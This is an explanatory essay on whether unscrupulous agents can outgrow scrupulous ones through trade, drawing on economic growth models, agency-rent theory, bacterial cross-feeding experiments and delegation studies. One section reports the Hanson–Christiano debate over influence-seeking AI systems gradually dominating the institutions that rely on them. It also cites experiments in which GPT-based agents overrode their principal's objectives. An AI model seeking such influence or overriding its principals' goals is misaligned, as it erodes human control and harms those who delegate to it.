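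Dependence on one supplier can develop even when trade is open and legal. In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that commerce can create relationships of dependence, influence and even domination. *International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025) starts from his observation that any sovereign country can interrupt its trade with another, or threaten to. Such a threat gives little power if stopping the trade would hurt both sides equally. Hirschman later returned to his argument about unequal relations in *Beyond asymmetry*.

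Dependence can raise θ above 100%, the maximum assumed in the growth model. Suppose that A buys a fresh list from B every month and dismisses the staff who used to research prices honestly. If B stopped supplying the list, A would lose 200 a month until it could rebuild, instead of the 100 that a list was originally worth. The bargaining range now runs from 40 to 200, and an equal split gives a price of 120. A pays this because losing the list would be worse, but it would have been better off if it had never started buying. B gains 80 a month from a trade whose surplus, compared with never having traded, is 60, so θ is 133%.

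Hirschman also described a defence, which an article on interest.co.nz connects to today's stockpiling of rare earths and the shift of trade towards friendly countries. A cannot stockpile lies, but it can use two suppliers and keep its honest researchers. Both precautions cost money every month, and A may be tempted to spend less on them while B is still cheap.

### Work the buyer cannot check

The other obstacle to competition is that A may not know what it has bought, which economists call a *principal-agent problem*. The principal delegates a task and the agent performs it, so here the buyer is the principal and the seller is the agent. An *agency rent* is the amount above the seller's minimum that the buyer has to pay because it can't fully observe what the seller knows or does.

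Suppose B could pose as a customer, at a cost of 40, or invent a plausible list for nothing. A pays w only if the list later proves accurate, which happens 90% of the time if B does the work and 40% of the time if B invents the list. B earns 0.9w − 40 on average from doing the work and 0.4w from inventing the list, so B does the work only if w is at least 80. At w = 80, A pays 72 on average, which is 32 more than the work costs, and B's share of the gain is 53%.

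Other sellers can't bid this rent down. A seller who offered to do the job for 60 would make 24 on average by inventing the list and only 14 by getting the real one, so A should turn the offer down. Better checking reduces the rent. If invented lists passed only 10% of the time, a payment of 50 would be enough, and B's share of the gain would be 8%.

Sellers could still compete the rent away by paying for the job in advance. A seller who gave A 32 up front would have no rent left but would still have a reason to do honest work. But poor sellers can't pay, and a rich one may fear that A will keep the money and declare the list false. If the work is illegal, no court will enforce the deal. Agency rents therefore come from hidden action combined with something that prevents advance payments, and they might fall as sellers become rich enough to make those payments.

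*The (ir)resistible rise of agency rents* (Biais and Landier, 2013) models sellers who choose how hard their work is to check. An investor can earn 1 per period alone, or hire a manager who earns more, say 1.5. Managers decide early in their careers how opaque their methods will be, and more opaque methods let them take more of the return. To prevent this, the investor has to pay them at least as much as they could take. In a one-period version, a manager who could take a fifth of the return must get 0.3, which leaves the investor 1.2. No manager can demand more than 0.5, because the investor would then do better alone. This limit disappears if the investor's scruples forbid it to do the work itself and it has no other use for the money. It might then accept a manager who could take nearly the whole 1.5.

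In principle, an investor could discourage opacity by holding an auction and picking the manager whose work is easiest to check. But Biais and Landier's managers mostly compete with the previous generation, and older managers are harder to motivate because they have less time left to collect deferred pay. Each generation can therefore be a little more opaque than the last, and rents gradually rise. Biais and Landier note that finance managers earned about as much as comparable managers elsewhere in 1980 and 70% more in 2006. Their account fits this rise, but so do others, including deregulation. In their model, a regulator can reset the process with an occasional period of intense monitoring.

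### Hanson and Christiano on agency rents

In 2019, Christiano suggested that AI systems which seek influence could gradually come to dominate the institutions that rely on them. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that this implied enormous agency rents and failures, and that he knew of no support for them in the large agency literature. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still produce modest rents. He compared humanity to a twelve-year-old monarch who is choosing advisers and is probably no worse off when the candidates become more capable.

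Hanson found it plausible that rents grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. In the growth model, this means θ stays about constant while the surplus grows.

Tom Davidson and a co-author asked Christiano whether his scenario implied such high rents, and reported in a 2020 post, *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, that he did not think so. In his view, ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer, and humans would share the world with a competitor. Unless there was a conflict, humans would still be better off in absolute terms, as Americans are when China grows. But humans would lose relative influence, which Christiano thinks they also care about.

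This argument doesn't establish how large the AI systems' cut, θ, is. While they own almost nothing, any positive cut that they keep and reinvest raises their share of wealth, but how large that share eventually becomes depends on θ. In the growth model, with equal reinvestment and no growth gap, a cut of 5% would leave them with 5% of the wealth.

Hanson responded that most of what slaves earned above subsistence went to their owners, and that most of the wealth AI generates could likewise go to whoever owns the AI. Christiano agreed that only agency rents would make the AI itself rich. So if B is software that makes 30 on a job and its owner takes 25, B has only 5 to spend on its own growth. Medieval rulers similarly took a share of moneylenders' profits by taxing them.

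But ownership only affects how B and its owner divide the seller's share. If the owner is as willing as B to profit from lies, unconstrained agents as a group still receive the full 30 and can spend it on more copies of B. Constrained agents get the money back only if they own B, and a rule against lying may well forbid owning a liar. Hanson's point is therefore a strong reason to doubt that AI systems will outgrow humans, but a much weaker reason to doubt that unscrupulous owners will outgrow scrupulous ones.

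The two also disagreed about how much the existing models show. Davidson and his co-author found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and they warned that small changes in the assumptions change the results in this field. Hanson objected that people can say this about any theory. He added that he had only put the burden of argument on those who think AI is a special case.

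The price-list example suggests how a cleverer seller might take more of the gain. As B gets better at inventing lists, A has to pay more for honest work, until B gets all of the gain at a pass rate of 54%. Beyond that point A loses by hiring B and should stop. A buyer that knows how good the inventions have become therefore limits its losses, as Hanson would expect, but one that doesn't know will go on paying for them. Economists rarely model buyers of the second kind, so the modest rents in their papers are weak evidence of how much such buyers would lose.

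Later work has looked more at what the buyer loses. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the analysis to language models that delegate to other language models and may not know what those models are doing or whether they have goals of their own. In an experiment described in a comment under Hanson's post, Phelps and Ranson (2023) found that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple shopping task. Overriding those objectives hurts the buyer, but it raises θ only if the agent, or someone behind it, gains as a result.

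Davidson and his co-author also saw a reason to expect low rents. AI sellers might face much fiercer competition than human experts do, because it is easier to copy an AI than to train another expert. They had first written that agents "will" get some rents, and changed this to "could" after Wei Dai asked why competing agents wouldn't bid them away. Copies have identical costs, so none of them can profit from being cheaper than the others. But copies may also find it easy to coordinate, which Hanson lists among the things that make agency harder, and all of them can invent the same plausible list. They also compete only if someone lets them. A company that controls the only suitable model can run a million copies and charge one price for all of them, so θ could be high in a market that seems to have many sellers.

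## What growth economics says about trade between fast and slow accumulators

In the growth model, trade held back a dominant group only because the group ran short of partners. Falling prices for its products can also hold it back. Economists have long asked whether a country that builds up capital faster than its trading partners will leave them behind for good. In some of their models, trade prevents this by making the fast grower's products cheaper. In others, one kind of household or trader ends up with everything even though everyone trades freely. The results differ largely because the models make different assumptions about whether the fast side can make, or buy up, whatever the slow side lives on.

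### How a fast grower lowers its own prices

In *The World Income Distribution*, Acemoglu and Ventura (2002) built a model in which trade alone could keep countries' incomes from diverging. They wanted to explain why the spread of incomes per worker had hardly changed between 1960 and 1990, even though some countries were more than 30 times as rich as others. If growth depended only on a country's own thrift, technology and laws, small differences in these would have driven incomes ever further apart. The model leaves out the two usual explanations for the stable spread, which are that poor countries copy technology and that each extra machine adds less output than the one before.

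In one growth model, each country makes its own set of products and sells them to the rest of the world. A country that builds factories faster than others has more of its products to sell, so their price falls. Its capital then earns less, which slows further building. The country also buys more from the others, which raises their prices and their returns on capital.

A country's *terms of trade* are the price of what it sells divided by the price of what it buys. In the model they equal

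p = (μ / y)^(1/(ε − 1)),

where y is the country's income relative to the world's and μ is the number of products it makes. The symbol ε is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily buyers swap one product for another. At an elasticity of 3, a 1% rise in one product's relative price cuts its relative sales by about 3%. If y grows while μ stays the same, p falls, and it falls less when ε is high.

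The country's capital grows at the rate

φ × p^τ − ρ.

The first term is the return on capital. It depends on φ, which measures how much new capital a given amount of spending buys, and on τ, the share of traded goods in the economy. The second term, ρ, is the fraction of wealth that people consume each year. When p falls, so does the return, until the country grows no faster than the world as a whole. It remains richer than the others but stops pulling away. In this model, even a small amount of trade gives every country the same growth rate in the long run.

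Now suppose that constrained agents are one country, selling permitted goods, and unconstrained agents are another, selling forbidden services. If the supply of forbidden services doubles relative to permitted goods, their relative price falls by 23% at an elasticity of 2.6, so the sellers' relative revenue still rises by 53%. At an elasticity of 1 the price halves and revenue stays the same. At 0.5 the price falls by three quarters, and the sellers earn half as much as before for twice the work. (Acemoglu and Ventura assume an elasticity above 1, which rules out countries growing poorer by producing more.)

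Trade links the two groups' growth most strongly when their products are poor substitutes. A stolen price list is useful only to a firm that has something to sell, so a large supply of cheap lists makes honest firms' goods more valuable. A bribe that wins a contract can take the place of a better product, so the effect is weaker in that case.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that without trade the unconstrained would earn 6% a year on their capital and the constrained 5%, that both consume 2% of their wealth a year, and that both make equally many products. The growth gap is then 1% a year, as in the earlier worked numbers. With trade, the equations give these resting points:

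| | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2.6 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traded goods are 30% of the economy | 58% | 73% | 92% | 99.6% |
| Traded goods are 10% of the economy | 71% | 95% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

With an elasticity of 2.6 and a traded share of 30%, both groups end up earning about 6.4% on their capital. That is more than either would earn alone, because each can use the other's products. The constrained group keeps up because its goods sell for 84% more than the unconstrained group's. But the table shows that two groups can grow at the same rate forever while one owns practically everything.

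Agents with moral constraints never vanish completely in this model, whereas in the earlier share formula a large enough growth gap eliminates them. They survive because the price of their products rises without limit as those products become rarer, and so does the return on making them. Real buyers would at some point stop buying, and a wide enough growth gap could then eliminate the constrained agents.

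The adjustment is also slow. Using typical values for rich countries, Acemoglu and Ventura calculate that a country closes about 1.1% of the gap to its resting point each year, so closing half the gap takes around 60 years. Actual countries seem to converge at about 2% a year, which suggests that other forces, such as the spread of technology, also contribute.

### How strong the effect is

In the simplest test of whether faster growth worsens a country's terms of trade, Acemoglu and Ventura compared countries between 1965 and 1985 and found no relationship. But they argued that this comparison mixes two kinds of growth. A country can grow by inventing better products, which lets it charge more, or by only building more of the same factories, which forces it to charge less.

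To isolate the second kind, they used the fact that countries which start out poor for their level of schooling and health tend to accumulate faster as they catch up. They predicted each country's growth from its income in 1965 and compared the prediction with the change in its terms of trade. Across 79 countries, each extra percentage point of this growth went with a decline of 0.6 percentage points in the terms of trade. This implies an elasticity of about 2.6, the value in the second column of the table.

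The estimate is imprecise, and Acemoglu and Ventura advise caution. Its standard error is 0.27, so the 95% confidence interval runs from below 0.1 to about 1.1, which corresponds to elasticities from 14 down to 1.9. In the example with a traded share of 30%, the unconstrained could end up with anywhere from 63% to more than 99.9% of the wealth. The data therefore support the direction of the effect, but are too imprecise to show whether the constrained would keep a third of the wealth or almost none.

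Countries that mainly export farm products do not fit the pattern. Ourens (2017), in *Uneven growth in the extensive margin*, found that they have tended to grow slowly and also to see their terms of trade worsen. Between 1965 and 2000, the correlation between changes in relative income and changes in the terms of trade was −0.07 for all countries and −0.20 excluding these exporters.

Ourens's explanation is that farming produces new kinds of goods more slowly than other industries do. In a model with one farming region and one manufacturing region, this makes no difference to relative welfare if people spend a fixed fraction of their budget on each type of good. If they like variety and can adjust their budgets, they gradually spend more on manufactures, and the farming region's share of world income shrinks. Growing slowly therefore protects a group only if others continue to want what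 it sells. A moral rule that rules out whole lines of new products could put constrained agents in the same position as the farming region.

### New products and copied products

A fast-growing economy can avoid lowering its prices by selling new products instead of more of its existing ones. Paul Krugman made this argument in 1989 about Japan, which grew quickly between 1955 and 1965 without its terms of trade getting worse. As Ourens recounts, demand for any one Japanese product may have been fairly fixed, but Japan kept adding new ones. In 2005 David Hummels and Peter Klenow reported that a wider range of goods accounts for 60% of the difference in export value between larger and smaller economies.

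In the equation for p, new products raise μ as y rises. If each 1% of extra relative income brings 0.6% more products, a figure borrowed from Hummels and Klenow, the unconstrained in the example would settle at 92% instead of 73%. If the number of products grew in proportion to income, the price would never fall and there would be no resting point.

Acemoglu and Ventura anticipated this objection in an extended version of their model, where countries choose how many products to make and each product needs a worker to run it. As a country gets richer, its wages rise in proportion, so adding a product gets more expensive and the number of products stops growing. More patient countries make more products and end up richer than others, but they don't grow faster forever. This argument relies on workers being scarce. If the sellers are software that can run another copy of itself to staff each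 new service, the cost of adding a service need not rise with their wealth, and they could keep growing faster than others.

A more basic difficulty is that unconstrained agents can also make the permitted goods. B can sell honest market research as well as stolen lists. In Acemoglu and Ventura's model, nobody else can make a country's products, which is why scarcity can push up their price. In the example, the constrained needed a price 84% above the other side's to keep up. If the unconstrained could make the same goods at an extra cost of 30%, the premium could never exceed 30%. Trade would slow the takeover, but the unconstrained would keep growing about two thirds of a percentage point a year faster, and their share would still approach 100%.

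Agents with moral constraints therefore need to sell something that their rivals cannot easily produce. Services that depend on trust, such as audits, testimony and safekeeping, are better candidates than grain or steel, which a liar can produce as well as anyone. Someone with a reputation for never lying can sell these services when a known liar cannot sell them at any price, provided customers can tell the two apart. Outsourcing could damage this advantage, since customers who learn that A hires liars may start to doubt A's audits too.

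### When the most patient household owns everything

In Acemoglu and Ventura's model, countries trade goods but cannot buy one another's factories. Models in which a single owner ends up with all the capital usually don't tie capital to a country. In 1980 the economist Robert Becker confirmed Ramsey's conjecture that the most patient households end up owning all the capital. His proof covers the long-run steady state of such an economy, with one good, one capital market and no borrowing against future wages.

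Suppose the patient household will maintain its wealth at a return of 3% a year, while the others need at least 4%. As long as capital earns more than 3%, the patient household keeps saving, and the growing stock of capital pushes the return down. Once the return drops below 4%, the others start to spend down their wealth. Eventually the return reaches 3%, the patient household owns all the capital, and the rest live on their wages. The low return discourages everyone equally, so it cannot hold back the fast accumulator in particular.

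If agents in one group could own firms in the other, this would undo the protection in Acemoglu and Ventura's model in a similar way. When permitted goods become scarce and expensive, the owners of the firms that make them gain. An unconstrained agent can buy those firms, let them keep operating honestly, and collect the profit.

But a common capital market also removes much of the handicap. If A can buy shares in any business its constraints permit, and those shares earn as much as other investments, A earns the same rate of return as B. Their relative wealth then depends on how much of that return each saves. Becker's result is therefore a problem for constrained agents only if their moral constraints make them save less, as impatient people do.

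### Does a scruple act like impatience?

In Acemoglu and Ventura's model, a scruple that makes investment less productive affects a country's relative income in the same way as impatience. Relative income depends on the productivity of investment, φ, divided by the return that the country's people require. A scruple that reduces φ by a sixth therefore lowers relative income as much as impatience that raises the required return by a fifth, because either change reduces the ratio by a sixth.

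The answer changes if everyone can trade freely in financial assets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied economies with *complete markets*, where traders can buy and sell a claim on every possible future event. They showed that a trader's long-run survival then depends only on patience and beliefs. Other tastes, such as a dislike of lying, can affect how traders behave but not whether they survive. On this account, scruples would not stop a patient and well-informed agent from surviving.

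For each trader one can compute a score,

ln β − I,

where β is the discount factor, meaning what a benefit next year is worth compared with the same benefit now, and I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. In an economy whose total output stays within fixed limits, a trader with a lower score than someone else eventually loses practically everything. Suppose two equally patient traders bet every year on an event whose true probability is 50%, and one of them thinks it is 60%. The error reduces that trader's score by about 0.02. With the logarithmic preferences that economists often assume, its wealth relative to the other's shrinks by about 2% a year on average, twice the growth gap in the worked example.

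Scruples might therefore harm an agent more by making its beliefs less accurate than by affecting its patience. If A refuses to spy, it knows less about its competitor than B does, and it will lose bets that depend on the competitor's prices. A can fix this by paying for the list. Blume and Easley also found that markets favour traders who learn from evidence according to the rules of probability, as long as they don't rule out the truth at the start. Among these traders, markets favour those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate. An agent that is barred from one source of information but learns well from the rest may still do better than an agent that spies but has a bad theory.

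Whether a scruple works like impatience also depends on how it affects its holder's wealth over time. An agent that spends 1% of its wealth every year checking that it has kept its rules grows exactly as if it had consumed that 1%. An agent that once turned down a profitable fraud has less wealth, but that wealth can still grow as fast as anyone's. A rule against debt or gambling may make its holder save more. *Survival in Speculative Markets* (Dindo, 2019) states conditions for survival in terms of "effective" discount factors and beliefs, which reflect how traders actually divide their consumption over time and across possible events. On this approach, one would compare how much constrained and unconstrained agents save and how well they invest, and their rules would matter only through their effect on those choices.

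The reassuring part of Blume and Easley's result depends on complete markets, and markets for forbidden work are far from complete. For example, A cannot buy insurance against betrayal by a liar it hires. Blume and Easley showed that when markets are incomplete, their conclusions can fail and traders' other preferences can affect who survives. Scruples could then be a disadvantage, but whether they are depends on which risks the people who hold them cannot trade.

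### Commodity prices and national wealth since 1962

None of these models measures how much different prices would have changed who owns what. *Terms of Trade and North-South Relations* (Keller, 2026), a World Inequality Lab working paper, attempts this for countries. Keller first built world price indices for farm products, fuel, minerals and manufactured goods from trade records covering 1962 to 2025. Mineral prices rose by about 500%, compared with 700% for prices in general, so minerals became a quarter cheaper in relative terms, while the volume traded grew more than 26-fold. Fuel prices rose far more than either, mostly because of the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, which Keller attributes largely to OPEC's bargaining power.

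The first simulation changes one commodity's price and leaves the quantities traded as they were. Each region then puts its whole gain into foreign assets, or covers its whole loss by borrowing abroad, at a common world rate of return. The outcome is the region's *net foreign wealth*, which is what its residents own abroad minus what foreigners own there:

| Scenario | Region | Net foreign wealth in 2025, simulated | Actual |
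|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals follow the price of fuel | Sub-Saharan Africa | +1,400% of GDP | about −43% |
| Farm products follow the price of fuel | Latin America | +490% | −30% |
| Fuel follows prices in general | Middle East and North Africa | −377% | +75% |

(For Latin America, the paper's introduction gives 600% instead of the 490% in its abstract.) Much smaller changes also have an effect. If minerals had cost 40% more throughout the period, Sub-Saharan Africa would have been a net creditor in 2025.

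In a second simulation, Keller has countries spend the gains on education and health at home. If farm prices had followed fuel prices, Latin America's income per person would have reached about €34,000 in 2025 instead of €15,000. A permanent 40% rise in mineral prices, which was enough to make Sub-Saharan Africa a creditor, would have done little for its living standards. The region would have started converging on middle-income countries only if mineral prices had been five times as high.

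Keller makes clear that these figures are upper bounds on a simplified calculation. The simulations assume that nobody buys less when prices multiply, that producers do not expand, and that governments and companies waste none of the money. The first assumption matters most. With Acemoglu and Ventura's elasticity of 2.6, a country that raised its price by 40% on its own would lose so many sales that its revenue would fall by about 42%. A group that includes almost every producer of something essential can charge much more before buyers stop buying. The oil exporters did this in the 1970s, although the high price later encouraged customers to save fuel and find other sources.

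Keller's income figures also cover the years after 1990, where Acemoglu and Ventura's picture of a stable world ends. From 1970 to 2025, income per person rose by 788% in East Asia and by 266% in Europe, and almost stagnated in Sub-Saharan Africa. Acemoglu and Ventura's model is consistent with this, because a country that starts to save more or adopts better technology moves towards a higher resting point. But the model could not have predicted East Asia's rise from the region's saving and technology in 1970. A forecast for constrained and unconstrained agents would also be wrong if either group changed how it saves or what it can make.

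## Experiments with trading bacteria

Many bacteria release nutrients that their neighbours absorb. If two strains each need a nutrient that the other makes, researchers can change how much one strain releases, let the mixture grow overnight, and count the cells of each strain. This is similar to rerunning the twentieth century with different export prices, which economists cannot do.

Bacteria also avoid a complication of the growth model, where a lot depended on whether buyers invested their gain or consumed it. A bacterium turns extra nutrients into more bacteria, so its gain from trade is growth. Microbiologists can measure that gain by how fast a culture grows, whereas economists can't observe how much a person benefits from a trade.

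### A model without prices

*An Economic Framework of Microbial Trade* (Tasoff, Mee and Wang, 2015) adapts the economic theory of market equilibrium to the exchange of nutrients between microbes. In the simplest version, cells of two species take in the same amount of sugar and turn it into two nutrients. Every cell needs both, and neither can replace the other, so the scarcer nutrient limits growth. Each species releases a set fraction of one nutrient into the shared liquid and divides its sugar between the two nutrients in the way that makes it grow fastest.

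Nothing in the model acts as a price, so cell numbers adjust instead. When species 1 becomes more common, each of its cells gets less of what species 2 releases, and species 1 grows more slowly. The ratio of the two populations therefore shifts until both grow at the same rate, much as shares settled in the growth model.

For this to happen, the species must differ in what they are relatively good at. Economists call this comparative advantage and use it to explain trade between countries. One unit of sugar might let a cell of species 1 make two units of the first nutrient or one of the second, while species 2 does the reverse. Tasoff and colleagues studied pairs that mirror each other in this way. The species never coexisted stably when there was no difference between them, and the greater the difference, the wider the range of release rates at which they did.

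A stripped-down example shows how the amount released affects shares. Suppose each cell makes 100 units of its own nutrient and none of the other. Cells of species 2 release 10 units each, and each species absorbs everything the other releases. As species 1 releases more, the mixture settles as follows:

| Released by each cell of species 1 | Share of species 1 | Supply of the scarcer nutrient per cell |
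|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 10 |
| 20 | 41% | 14 |
| 40 | 33% | 20 |
| 73 | 27% | 27 |
| 80 | 20% | 20 |
| 90 | 10% | 10 |

When species 1 releases 20 units instead of 10, species 2 grows faster until it is 1.4 times as common as species 1. Each cell of species 1 then has more partners supplying it, so species 1 grows faster too. Above about 73 units, species 1 keeps too little of its own nutrient, and both species grow more slowly. Species 1 grows equally fast whether it releases 40 units or 80, but at 80 it makes up a much smaller share of the population.

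Tasoff and colleagues found the same pattern in their fuller model. A species that releases more always loses share, but the community grows fastest at a middle level of release. The amount released is somewhat like the price A pays B for a list, because a higher price also gives the other side more of the gain.

### More cells, smaller share

Tasoff and colleagues tested this with two strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. One could not make the amino acid phenylalanine and the other could not make arginine, so on sugar and salts they could grow together but not alone. The researchers gave the strain that could not make phenylalanine an adjustable pump for releasing arginine, and kept its partner's release of phenylalanine constant.

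Raising the pump from about 0 to 0.1 of its highest setting cut the arginine exporter's share of the cells from 73% to 59%. But after 24 hours, the exporter had 380 million cells instead of 140 million, a 2.7-fold increase. These figures imply that its partner had about 264 million cells instead of 52 million, a fivefold increase.

The exporter gained in absolute terms but lost in relative terms, like A in the price-list example. Both were possible because the flask had room for more cells, and the faster exchange more than tripled their total number. If the flask could have held only a fixed number of cells, the same fall in share would have cut the exporter's numbers by about a fifth. At high pump settings the exporter did badly by both measures, because growth slowed while its share kept falling.

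The experiment had only three replicates at each setting, but another laboratory has since found the same effect on shares. In *Uptake and leakage rates differentially shape community arrangement and composition*, Pignon, Holló and colleagues (2025) grew two *E. coli* strains on agar plates, one unable to make proline and the other unable to make tryptophan. The strain that needed proline made up about 76% of the colony. Its share rose when its partner overproduced proline and fell when it overproduced tryptophan itself. The researchers also controlled the shares in liquid cultures by changing how much the strains leaked.

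Pignon and colleagues then made both strains overproduce at once. The strain that needed proline lost share of the population, apparently because its release of tryptophan had increased more than its partner's release of proline. From a fitted model, they estimated that tryptophan leakage rose 34-fold and proline leakage 6.6-fold.

These results support one step of the argument about outsourcing, that a party can gain from a trade while strengthening its partner even more. They provide little evidence about how large the seller's share of the gains would be, because the researchers set the release rates by altering genes, so no strain could hold out for better terms or threaten to switch partners.

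### When trade does not protect the weaker side

*Paradoxes in leaky microbial trade* (Kallus, Miller and Libby, 2017) presents a mathematical model of two types of cell that exchange two nutrients. Every cell can make both nutrients, both leak through its membrane, and each type adjusts its production to grow as fast as it can. In this model, if one type is worse than the other at making both nutrients, it dies out.

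The weaker type does gain from trade, as in the economists' theory of comparative advantage, where even a country that is worse at everything gains. At any given mixture of the two types, both grow faster with trade than without it, but the stronger type always grows faster than the weaker. The theory does not need to cover one type replacing the other, because countries that trade do not normally replace one another's populations. A type that is slightly better at one task but much worse at the other may still be replaced, just as trade in the growth model could not make up for too large a growth gap.

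Where the types do coexist, Kallus and colleagues found three results that they call paradoxes.

**Getting better at one's speciality can reduce one's share.** Suppose type 1 makes only nutrient A and type 2 makes only nutrient B. If little is lost to the surroundings, the share of type 2 settles at

a / (a + b),

where a is the amount of A that a type 1 cell can make and b is the amount of B that a type 2 cell can make. If a and b are both 1, each type has half of the population. If b rises to 4, type 2 falls to 20%, because fewer of its cells can now supply everyone. Each cell also gets 60% more of both nutrients, so the whole population grows faster.

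This counts against the fear that a seller of forbidden work will take over by becoming very good at it. The result is an extreme case of the falling prices that hold back fast-growing countries, because here the two products cannot replace each other at all. The result also depends on the seller having nothing else to do. Before type 1 has specialised completely, improvements in making B raise the share of type 2.

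**Getting better at one's weaker task can slow everyone's growth.** As type 2 improves at making A, it spends less effort on B. Its share rises, but the population grows more slowly until the improvement makes up for the lost specialisation. A buyer that learns to do without its supplier might face the same choice between share and growth. If the buyer trains its staff to research prices honestly, but they are worse at it than the supplier is at lying, the buyer may protect its share but slow growth for both. The same applies to a seller that moves into its customers' business.

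**Controlling one's partner can backfire.** Kallus and colleagues let type 1 set the production of both types to maximise its own immediate growth. Its share rose, but the population grew more slowly than when each type set its own production for its own benefit. In one example that started with equal numbers, type 1 would eventually have had more cells if it had left its partner alone, but only after multiplying about 1,400-fold. A seller that exploits a dependent buyer could therefore eventually do worse than if it hadn't, but it may be well ahead for a long time before then.

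Kallus and colleagues also simulated how such traits would spread among many small patches, each founded by two cells. Types that were better at their speciality replaced their ancestors and then settled at a lower share of the total. A type that could control others failed to spread when it started rare, because patches without it produced more cells. If it started common enough, it drove every other type extinct, which left no other types for it to control.

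### Strains that take and give nothing

B gives A something in return for its money. Biologists have done more work on *cheaters*, strains that absorb what others release and contribute nothing. Cheaters are more like the thieves in the growth model than like B. Tasoff and colleagues point out that a cheater could invade their trading pairs, and recent experiments show when this happens.

In *Low initial metabolite production enhances stability in syntrophic bacterial consortia*, Ye, Dunn and colleagues (2026) mixed an *E. coli* strain that could not make lysine with one that could not make arginine. Over 27 days, seven of ten mixtures collapsed. In the three that survived, the strain lacking lysine had initially supplied its partner with less arginine.

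To find out why releasing a lot of amino acids might be dangerous, Ye and colleagues added a third strain that could make neither of the two being traded. When the original pair released little, the third strain declined, even if it started with ten times as many cells as the pair. When the pair released a lot, the third strain survived and sometimes became more common. The surplus had probably spread through the liquid, where any cell could absorb it. The pair also benefited less and less from increasing production, and their growth levelled off.

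Outsourcing should leak less than this, because a payment goes to a particular seller. But some of what a buyer pays for can spread. If A's money helps B develop a convincing false identity, other liars can copy it, including ones who would rather rob A than work for A.

*Dispersal promotes stability and persistence of exploited yeast mutualisms* (Liu and Vidal, 2025) examines what happens in yeast after a cheater wins. Some strains supplied lysine and others supplied adenine, while the cheater consumed lysine and supplied nothing. The cheater competed with the adenine suppliers, which had to use resources to make adenine. Once it had eliminated them, the lysine suppliers starved for lack of adenine, and then the cheater starved too. Between 75% and 80% of the isolated communities collapsed within eight weeks. None collapsed when the researchers restocked declining strains from communities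 where those strains were thriving. A takeover can therefore destroy what the winner lives on, though in this case the adenine suppliers had already been eliminated.

Cells in a stirred flask cannot avoid a cheater. *Economic microbiology* (Bragazzi, Woldegerima and Siri, 2024) reviews the wider theory of biological markets, in which animals compare partners and favour the more reliable ones. Bacteria can get part of this advantage from where they grow. *Time of first contact determines cooperator success in a three-member microbial consortium* (Los, Fecker and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with two cooperating strains and a cheater on plates. The cheater and one cooperator both needed amino acids from the other cooperator, so it mattered which of them reached it first. The cheater's final share of the cells ranged from about 20% to almost 70%, depending on the starting mixture.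 Slowing the competing cooperator with an antibiotic helped the cheater.

Ye and colleagues observed something a little closer to a refusal to trade. When they paired an original strain with a partner that had evolved to supply little, the original strain cut its own supply within three days, so genes do not completely fix how much a strain gives. The cut made the trade shrink further and further, because each strain had less to live on and supplied less in turn.

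Strains that release less keep a larger share, so Kallus and colleagues expect evolution to favour them wherever nothing selects for faster growth of the whole community. Two evolution experiments found exceptions. In *Differences in the fitness effects of traded resources shape traits and persistence* (2026), yeast that supplied lysine evolved to release more of it when they had no other source of adenine, probably because their partners had become scarce. In *Enhanced metabolic entanglement emerges during the evolution of an interkingdom microbial community* (2024), *E. coli* and yeast first evolved to absorb more of what they received, and then the *E. coli* evolved to share more, to its own detriment. A party that cannot live without its supplier can benefit from giving up some of its share to keep the supplier alive.

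### When one side no longer needs the other

Like an agent with a moral constraint, a strain that cannot make arginine has to get from others what it does not produce itself. This inability can even be useful. In one of Tasoff and colleagues' numerical examples, the fastest stable growth was about 30% higher when each species had lost the ability to make the nutrient it was bad at making, because it no longer wasted sugar on that nutrient.

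But in these experiments each partner lacks an ability that the other has, whereas B can do everything A does and can also lie. The closest bacterial equivalent of B is a strain that makes all its own amino acids. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* (Melero-Jiménez, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) compared such a strain with a pair of *E. coli* strains that depended on each other for isoleucine and methionine. The self-sufficient strain grew at 0.07 per hour, and the pair at 0.04.

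The pair nevertheless lived together stably for about 80 generations. Melero-Jiménez and colleagues then repeated the experiment with enough salt or toxic chemical to push such pairs towards extinction. Of 48 populations in each treatment, 37 recovered from the salt and 41 from the chemical. In every population that recovered, the strain that had needed isoleucine had evolved another way to make it, and the strain that used to supply it had disappeared.

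The main weakness seems to have been dependence on a partner. The self-sufficient strain did not crash under the same stresses, and neither did the dependent strains when the researchers supplied the missing amino acids. This suggests that, for a constrained agent, a long period of stable trade is poor evidence of what will happen in a crisis. The surviving bacteria survived by starting to make what they had previously obtained from others, which an agent that keeps its rule cannot do.

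## Experiments with people who hire others to do wrong

People can choose a supplier with few scruples, whereas bacteria in a stirred flask take nutrients from whichever neighbour releases them. If most buyers choose such suppliers, those suppliers will get most of the work. Economists and psychologists have studied these choices in laboratory experiments, where they know what each supplier did and what everyone earned.

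### Hiring someone to be selfish

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments on sharing money. Some participants repeatedly decided how much to give to a recipient, while others hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Agents who shared less won more clients, so a client could get a selfish result by leaving any agent who gave money away, without having to ask for it.

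Keeping money takes no skill, so these agents had no expertise to offer. Hamman and colleagues suggest that people also delegate to avoid direct responsibility for selfish or unethical behaviour. The agent may not feel responsible either, because he thinks he is only carrying out orders.

It is less clear whether the clients chose agents who were already selfish or gave agents a reason to become selfish. An agent who wants clients can learn to share less, and if most people would do so, the money doesn't go to a distinct group without moral constraints. In a supplementary study for *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues avoided this problem by letting clients choose among agents whose past behaviour was already on record.

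The agents had done a standard honesty test, in which people see a die roll, report the number, and earn more for higher numbers. Principals preferred agents who had lied, whether human or machine. They were also more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. At least in this task, buyers reward the least scrupulous suppliers when they can identify them.

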